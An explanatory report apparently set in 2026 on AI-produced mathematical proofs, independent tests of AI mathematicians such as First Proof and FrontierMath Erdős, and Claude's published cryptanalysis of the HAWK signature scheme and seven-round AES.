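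Producing more Lean code quickly would not necessarily help. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, is generally optimistic about AI's role but warns that a rushed effort to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

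### Importance and originality

The result about the zeta function received the most attention. Some of this function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, their real parts are all exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The model's 199-page paper proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

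This means the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). If x is 10²⁴, the error is at most roughly 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10¹².

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", The Straits Times reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result, and said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove it without proving the whole hypothesis. Opinions of its originality were lower. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much". They note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a method for counting primes, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.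 A theorem can be worth a Fields Medal for its result even if the proof contains few new ideas. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it presumably took far more than three hours of computing.

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all of these zeros at 1/2 and makes the 7/8 bound for the zeta function obsolete. The October paper also gives the bound for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The Riemann hypothesis does not cover those functions, so its proof does not by itself replace that part of the paper.

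Experts have not judged most of the other 371 results in nearly as much detail. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. That 18% is about twice the model's overall rate, which suggests that the model did not succeed only on neglected problems. But an AI-generated ranking is a weak substitute for the opinions of people who work on the problems.

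### What mathematicians asked for

A week before the release, OpenAI received detailed advice on how to publish it. The company had approached several leading mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they decided to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who both assessed the unit distance proof in May. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

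AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. OpenAI followed some of them.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No more testing of advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continued testing and gave no access to the model |
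| The prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average computing figure |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose the problems | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems, but no record of the individual failures |
| A search for related earlier ideas, with citations | Promised better citations in future releases |
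| A scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Lean proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half of the papers |

The missing prompts matter because a prompt can contain a hint. Gowers noted in May that even the advice to look for a counterexample can help, and 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples. OpenAI said that most results took a single prompt, which rules out long conversations for those results but doesn't show what the prompts contained.

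With a list of the failures, mathematicians could also judge how hard the 4,000 problems were. Solving 5.9% would be much more impressive if most of the unsolved ones were as famous as the Riemann hypothesis than if they were mostly routine questions from the ends of recent papers. Access to the model would have been more useful still, because independent testers could then have chosen their own problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom did. OpenAI's reason for declining was that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields faster. This is a reason to run the tests, but it does not explain why the company withheld most of the prompts.

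The poor writing was probably the easiest problem to avoid. AGMAI had asked labs to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and no unnecessary jargon. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer reports that a colleague asked Anthropic's Claude for a better version of one of the papers and got one. The blogger wonders why OpenAI didn't do the same.

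### Yang–Mills and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI released two more major results, both with Lean proofs. The first concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The model proved that it does for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

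A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. Lean had already checked the logic, but it cannot check whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by a quantum theory, so the experts' acceptance added evidence on that point. Lean also cannot check who had an idea first. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on. Wood had made the same complaint about the unit distance paper in May, and AGMAI had asked labs in September to prevent this.

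The second result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard it is to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. An algorithm that took about 2^(n/log n) steps, for instance, would refute it, since n/log n eventually falls below cn however small c is. That number of steps still grows very quickly, so P versus NP, the question of whether problems like 3-SAT have truly fast algorithms, remains open.

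The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. That is a stronger check than rereading the original, because somebody who finds a shorter proof of a theorem has understood why it is true. Anthropic also published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Specialists still have a lot of work to do on the consequences, because many papers had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to show that other problems are hard, and those results have now lost their support.

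### Are solved problems the right goal?

Some mathematicians object to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems, even when the proofs are correct. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding, and that companies do harm by treating famous problems as a benchmark. A person who solved a famous problem usually had to develop ideas that others could learn and reuse, so a solution was a fairly reliable sign that understanding had grown. It is not a reliable sign when a model writes a proof that nobody can follow.

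The best reply is that a correct proof gives people something to understand, even if its first version is opaque. Knowing whether a statement is true saves them from spending years trying to prove something false, and they can then look for a better argument. The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the work that followed the unit distance proof both support this reply. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October took a similarly constructive view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians embrace the new tools, use formal proof to supplement their existing practice, and change academic incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. If problems become easy to solve, universities can give more credit for explaining the solutions.

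This reply depends on enough people having the time and desire to explain the proofs. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, and AGMAI wants existing non-profit institutions, rather than the labs, to decide how to spend such money. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a famous assumption, and many specialists were ready to study its refutation at once. A paper on an obscure conjecture may go unread for much longer if it is written so badly that an editor who loves the problem would reject it.

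## Tests whose questions mathematicians set

OpenAI chose the problems in its October release and decided which results to publish. A lab has much less room to be selective if outsiders set the questions before any model has tried them and publish the result for every question. Mathematicians organised several such tests in 2026. The best known is First Proof, which eleven of them launched in February. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that they were frustrated with AI companies for claiming proofs without being transparent.

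### Ten unpublished questions

A test of research mathematics is difficult to design because a model can look up the answer to a published problem, and nobody knows how hard an unsolved one is. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided both issues by using questions that had come up in their own research and that they had solved but never published or discussed in public. Each proof was about five pages or less, and most of the results were lemmas, the intermediate steps toward a larger theorem.

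The group released ten questions with encrypted answers on 5 February and decrypted the answers on 13 February. Encryption kept the answers from the models and prevented the organisers from changing them later. Anyone could enter, using any model. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but could not enforce this, and they had no grading scheme. They said the exercise was not yet a benchmark.

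### What OpenAI and Google said they had solved

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems one minute after the deadline. It first thought that six were probably correct. The organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis then convinced it that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, and by 20 February OpenAI was claiming "at least five".

OpenAI also disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training that week, so the later attempts came from a more capable version than the earlier ones. Under First Proof's rules, an AI should not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content". A suggestion to retry a particular strategy arguably breaks that rule, and OpenAI did not say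 which of the five proofs had benefited from one.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system built on its Gemini model, and sent its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six problems without human intervention and gave no answer to the other four. They counted the better of two runs on each problem, one by a version of Aletheia that solved four problems and one by a version that solved five.

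Google found its own graders, at least two academic mathematicians for each problem, some of them partly affiliated with the company. They disagreed only about problem 8, where five of seven accepted the proof. None found an error, but they differed over whether a sketchy passage was acceptable in a proof meant to be "publishable after minor revisions". Google's total is therefore five or six problems, depending on how one reads that phrase.

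The two totals don't show which company had the better model. Both companies solved problems 5, 9 and 10, but the rest of their solutions were to different problems, and together they solved eight of the ten. The organisers were not satisfied with the results. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself.

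### The organisers run the tests themselves

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system on their own cloud account. They turned down offers to test the labs' internal models and accepted only systems that used publicly available ones. Each system had 24 hours and one try at ten new problems. The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" from university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to attempt, check and revise a proof.

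Thirty specialists graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the verdict on each answer, along with the referees' reports, the costs and the computer logs. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A revision was minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the error without anyone needing to review the correction.

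Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a 70% score for any system, since it combines the successes of all four. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems in a run that cost $3,186. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed on five, and its run cost $117.

The referees caught errors that most readers would have missed. For problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and Guth's paper contains nothing like it. For problem 5, ChatGPT claimed that a property holds everywhere, but the result it cited gives the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The organisers remarked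 that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

The contributors had also written down beforehand how hard each problem was and what idea it needed. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, said that a good graduate student who knew his recent paper on Möbius bands could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone without the paper might work on it for years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. None of them credited him properly, and two even reused his letter labels. The original question had been open for almost 50 years, and someone who knew only that would have been far too impressed by the solutions.

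The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how hard it would be for the models. Problem 6 came out of four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians, but two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, but no system made substantial progress on it. The ten problems were also not typical lemmas. The contributors had tried them on several public models beforehand, and none of those models had solved any.

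### The October round

The third batch, in October, used longer problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages, and penalised wrong answers so that a system scored better by not answering than by answering wrongly. ProofCouncil, by then using GPT-6 Astra among other models, got nine of the ten right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone got seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: MerLean, another harness, got four; Anthropic's entry got three and declined to answer five; and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none.

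| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who graded the answers | Experts the labs consulted, and open discussion | 30 referees, without knowing the system | 30 referees, without knowing the system |
| OpenAI's result | 5, after withdrawing one | 5 | 7 |
| Best result by any entrant | 6, one of them disputed | 6 | 9 |

The organisers say in their press release that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in June. Based on the June verdicts, the rise was three, from six to nine. The organisers seem to have credited it with a June problem that it couldn't answer because OpenAI's servers returned errors. They thought it would probably have solved that problem. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed. The systems almost certainly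 improved, but two sets of ten problems can't show by how much.

Citation was still a weakness. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

Tao cites First Proof as an independent assessment of AI on new mathematics. He has some stake in it because he was one of the researchers behind UCLA's entry in June. Anthropic and OpenAI have given First Proof unrestricted donations, which help pay the referees but not the organisers. In the second batch, contributors could test their questions only on services that promised to keep no data, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model OpenAI was about to enter.

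### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

Outsiders had set the questions in earlier tests too, but the labs still controlled other important parts of the testing. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's scripts by the criteria they used for the students, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its scripts. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which were not public, and that losing a single point would have meant silver.

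Even Google's certificate covered only the answers. The organisers said they could not validate the labs' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. Terence Tao made a similar point at the time about human contestants. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold if they had several days instead of four and a half hours per session, could work together, or had a team leader who submitted only the best attempt and withdrew if none was good. A score therefore means little unless the lab also states the time allowed, the number of attempts and how it chose among them.

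FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult problems from Epoch AI. The problems are private and have answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

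Epoch AI then began to withhold some problems from OpenAI, its funder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 test problems in the hardest section, with solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Comparing a model's results on the two sets can reveal signs of an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 it couldn't. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it held, the model would probably have done better on those, though the held-back problems may be easier for models.

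OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that that model scored 98% on the same section. If the section still has 48 problems, the model missed only one, so it solved at least 19 of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. The old suspicion hardly matters for this score. But the section is now too easy to show which of the best models is better.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's test, which Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, uses problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's claim about "previously unsolved" problems the year before, went through the 652 open problems on his site and picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These became the test's 68 conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random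 from recent papers, so its results should be more informative about ordinary open questions and less informative about important ones.

Tao found four faults in the labs' evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth, the lack of comparison between models, and designed their rules to address all five.

| Fault in the labs' evidence | Rule in FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Labs announce successes but not failures | The list is fixed, and every result counts |
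| Labs leave out the cost and number of attempts | One attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours |
| People may have guided the model | The model works alone, in software that anyone can inspect |
| The answer may already be in print | All the problems were open in August 2026 |
| Different models face different problems | Every model gets the same list and budget |

The fourth rule is the weakest, since a proof of an open problem can still be a small variation on a known argument. Solutions will also end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff.

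Requiring the proofs in Lean removes the need for thirty referees each time a new model comes out. The researchers took the Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures from an existing public collection. They had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch AI was looking for more experts to check the statements.

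GPT-6 Astra's two solutions gave it an official score of 3%, and no other model scored above zero. During the same run, Astra also solved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two, starting from 1, form such a set, and their largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

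This result did not count because it had cost $405, and the limit was $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers tracked the cost using an older model's prices, which were about half as high, and the run went on too long. They applied the limit afterwards. A company announcing its own results would probably have presented problem 1 first.

The researchers also gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and did not count them in the score. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, using more than $220,000 of computing. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt can fail on a problem the model is able to solve. But 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

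The 3% may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model must translate its proof into Lean within the same budget. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that found such a proof for $100 and spent the other $200 failing to formalise it would score zero.

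## Claude's attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and on shortened AES

Cryptographers test a new scheme by publishing its full details and inviting everyone to break it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model known until then mainly for finding software flaws, had found a serious weakness in one such scheme, HAWK. The company also announced a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

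### Signatures, bits and a public competition

A digital signature shows that a message or website comes from its supposed source. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. An attacker who works out the secret key from the public one can forge signatures.

Designers measure a scheme's security by estimating how many steps the best known attack would take, and they write the number as a power of two. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each extra bit doubles that number.

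Large quantum computers, if built, could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for additional schemes that would resist them. After 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round on 14 May 2026 (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST liked its performance but asked researchers to study the mathematical problem behind it more closely.

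### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic made both claims on 28 July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Claude took 60 hours to improve the best known attack on HAWK, "effectively cutting its key strength in half". It also says that Claude made the best attacks on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. Anthropic said that neither result affected any system in use.

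The researcher who worked with Claude on HAWK was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an analysis on a website about quantum security, concludes that a publishable attack now takes about $100,000 and a week. But that estimate is based on two successes, and Anthropic did not say how many other schemes the model had studied without finding anything, so the average cost of a success could be much higher.

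### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK's secret key is a tidy description of a lattice, and its public key is a scrambled description of the same lattice. HAWK-n uses a lattice with 2n dimensions, so the lattice in the smallest version, HAWK-256, has 512. An attacker can recover the secret key by finding very short vectors in the lattice, but this requires solving intermediate problems, and the work grows exponentially with their dimension. HAWK's designers calculated that these problems would have 211 dimensions for HAWK-256.

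*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, explains how the new attack makes the problems smaller. The numbers in a HAWK key are sums of powers of a symbol ζ, rather like polynomials. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power but leaves the rules of arithmetic intact, so it is a symmetry of the number system. The attack uses this symmetry in three steps.

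1. Call the secret key B and its flipped version B′. The product V = B⁻¹B′ records how the flip changes the key. The attacker doesn't know B, but V satisfies equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions to these equations form a new lattice with only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. An existing algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can find those shortest vectors by solving problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions.
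3. A method that Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles published in 2025 turns V into a working key.

For HAWK-256, the dimension falls from 211 to 129. Anthropic's announcement reports a drop from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁶ or about 67 million. The paper's own figures give a smaller saving. A standard estimate for solving one such problem in d dimensions is 2^(0.292d) steps, which is about 2⁶² for 211 dimensions and 2³⁸ for 129, a factor of 2²⁴ or about 17 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out the mismatch and criticizes other coverage for copying the announcement.

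The discrepancy hardly matters for HAWK-256, because Straznickas and Weis ran the attack and recovered the secret keys for two public keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. However, HAWK's designers had published this version as a practice target for attackers and never proposed it for real use.

### What "half the key strength" means

Halving the number of bits of security reduces the number of steps in an attack to its square root, so a scheme that once took 2¹⁵⁰ steps to break would take 2⁷⁵. A reader could easily take "half" to mean half as many steps, which would reduce HAWK's security by only one bit.

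The two larger versions started with so much security that they are still hard to break at half their original strength.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the problems before the attack | 452 | 940 |
| Dimension with the attack | 257 | 513 |
| Steps before the attack | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| Steps with the attack, proven upper limit | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| Steps with the attack, heuristic estimate | about 2⁸¹ | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

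The dimension falls to a little over half its original value, but whether the strength also halves depends on the estimate. Under the proven limits, HAWK-512 keeps 72% of its bits of security and HAWK-1024 keeps 63%. Under the heuristic estimates, they keep 54% and 51%. The proof has to use pessimistic assumptions, which for HAWK-512 means allowing for about 2²² separate lattice problems at 2⁸⁶ steps each, or 2¹⁰⁸ steps in total. But in the HAWK-256 attack, a single run of the main search was enough to find the necessary vectors.

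Anthropic calls the larger versions impractical to attack, and the proven figure of 2¹⁰⁸ steps clearly supports this. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about ten million years to finish. The heuristic figure of 2⁸¹ steps supports this less strongly, since the same machine would finish in under a month. That calculation leaves out the overhead of moving data in and out of memory, which would be very large. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512.

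### Confirmation and withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it. On 28 July Weis posted it to NIST's public mailing list. The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied within hours that the result checked out independently. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next morning, about 17 hours after the post, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic security assessments. The company points out that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics before the public post.

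The withdrawal by HAWK's designers is stronger evidence that the attack works than any outside endorsement, because they knew the scheme best and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme because they concluded that a repaired version would be too large to compete. Doubling the keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was compact and fast. One participant on the mailing list had already pointed out that HAWK-1024's public key and signature together were about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, an existing standard.

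They also told Anthropic where its paper needed to credit earlier work. Straznickas and Weis thank them for this and say AI assistance makes proper attribution harder. After OpenAI published its papers on unit distances and Yang–Mills theory, both drew complaints about missing credit. A similar review before publication might have prevented this.

### How much of the attack was new

Markku-Juhani Saarinen wrote in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), his slides for an August workshop, that "Most ingredients were well known to the HAWK Team". Matthew Green agreed on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack extends familiar tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. He still considered the result very meaningful because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard.

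Van Gent and Pulles had shown in 2025 that a certain kind of symmetry would weaken HAWK, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says that in hindsight only one modest step was missing. Ducas adds that the last step is often easier because researchers know where to go, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

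These people are best placed to judge, but the step probably looks smaller now than it did before July. Earlier attacks on the underlying problem had used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, and NIST said in its May report that the existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. The person who took the same step later that week may also have known that an attack existed, which is a large hint. Cong Ling of Imperial College London, who had also been attacking HAWK, told the mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". His view is compatible with van Gent's, because people had chosen the direction and done most of the work, and a model then finished it before they did.

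Hengyi Luo told the mailing list about a separate attack on HAWK produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. It uses a different method from Mythos Preview's attack and is weaker, because it requires solving problems in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, which is 769 for HAWK-1024 rather than 513. The HAWK team was still verifying it when Anthropic's result came out. If it is correct, the breaking of HAWK is better evidence of what several leading models could do by the summer of 2026 than of what sets Mythos Preview apart from its competitors.

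### A human claim that failed a test

In June, Nelson, Limbrey and two colleagues had claimed a much stronger result. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026), described a "Guessing Game" attack that would run in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow only as a power of n. Larger keys could not have protected HAWK from such an attack. The argument depended on four unproven assumptions, which the researchers found very plausible but had not tested, and they stated that they were not claiming HAWK was broken.

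The algorithm repeatedly scrambles the public key until it finds an unusually easy case. The fourth assumption is that the probability of one necessary lucky event falls only slowly as n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Saarinen implemented the algorithm with two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, over two days and a few hundred prompts, and tested it on toy versions of HAWK. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials with n = 8 and in none of 51 trials with n = 16.

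The 51 failures are weak evidence by themselves. If the success rate had stayed at 17 in 2,467, there would still have been a 70% chance that all 51 trials failed. Saarinen's count of ideal classes is much stronger evidence against the assumption. The algorithm needs a mathematical object called an ideal to fall into one particular class. When n doubled, the average number of classes rose from 242 to 87,330, so the chance of landing in the right one fell by a factor of about 360. Under the assumption, it could fall only by about half.

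Nelson and colleagues conceded the point on 30 June, five days after posting the paper. They had left many ideals out of their count, and they now think the algorithm takes longer than polynomial time. Independent experiments supported the other three assumptions. Apon also took part in these discussions, a month before he confirmed Anthropic's attack. Reviewers thus tested the human claim in much the same way as the AI one, and only the human claim failed.

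### Seven rounds of AES

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. AES has been a standard for 25 years, and the margin is still large. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key.

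Anthropic's attack reaches only seven rounds of AES and improves on a 2013 attack. Both attacks need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which are blocks that the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt with the same secret key. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a blog post explaining the attack, streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The attack would therefore be useless in practice even if AES had only seven rounds.

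In the 2013 attack, the attacker guesses nine bytes of key material in the outer rounds, computes a fingerprint of the middle rounds, and looks it up in an enormous table. The model found a new fingerprint that does not depend on one of those nine bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker makes 256 times fewer guesses. Computing the new fingerprint in the obvious way would cancel the whole saving, but the model also found several faster ways to compute it. The estimated work falls from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which gives the claimed speed-up of 200 to 800 times.

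Specialists usually judge such an attack by whichever is largest of its time, data and memory. Here that is the data, which is still 2¹⁰⁵. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, say that on this measure the overall complexity "has not improved". They also describe a variant that needs less data but more time and memory, so that all three are about 2⁹⁶. The largest of the three in the best earlier attack was 2⁹⁹, so by this standard the variant is an improvement by a factor of about 6.5.

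They also timed the main parts of both attacks on a real computer. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster after they added their own optimisations to the old one. The second comparison is a fairer test of the new fingerprint because both attacks use the same optimisations.

Outside commentators were less impressed by the AES result than by the HAWK attack. Green called it a "modest constant-factor improvement" and much less interesting, and doubted whether a theoretical speed-up would hold in practice. The blog post described it as clever but incremental. Both assessments were about how much the result mattered, and neither reported a check of the full argument. Six specialists commented on an early draft, including Patrick Derbez and Jérémy Jean, two of the three people who developed the 2013 attack. Their comments are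 reassuring but don't amount to an endorsement of the draft.

Anthropic says the model found the attack on shortened AES "almost entirely autonomously". The prompts Anthropic published contain no cryptographic ideas, but the model would probably have stopped without the researcher's pressure to continue. Early runs ended with the model reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it to try seven rounds, refused to let it switch to another cipher, and kept asking for something worth publishing.

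### Attacks that run and attacks that can't

Someone who knows nothing about lattices can test the HAWK-256 attack. They generate a random key pair, give Anthropic's published program only the public key, and check whether it returns a secret key whose signatures HAWK's own software accepts. A program without a working attack could not pass this test by luck. The test doesn't cover the figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which still depend on a mathematical argument.

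Claude took about a week to produce the attack on shortened AES. Nasr and Carlini, who are not experts in cryptography, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Nobody can run the full attack, so they tested it in pieces.

- They ran the complete attack on a miniature relative of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but skipped the two impossible parts. They used their knowledge of the key to pick out the rare pair of messages that the attack has to find, and they built the one correct table entry instead of the whole table.
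- They proved in Lean that wrong guesses will rarely match the table by accident. The theorem covers a longer fingerprint than the one the attack stores, and it assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data. They say themselves that their case rests on the measurements more than on this proof.

Together these tests make a basic error unlikely. The exact speed-up is less certain, because it depends on how the parts of the attack would behave at a scale too large to test.

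Saarinen argued on the mailing list that AI-assisted attacks should always come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. A demonstration can make even a very new result believable, as with an attack Anthropic also reported on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the model's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet written up the attack or worked out exactly how much data it needs, but was already much more confident that the attack was correct than it could be about one it couldn't run.

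## Mythos Preview: was it better at hacking than earlier models?

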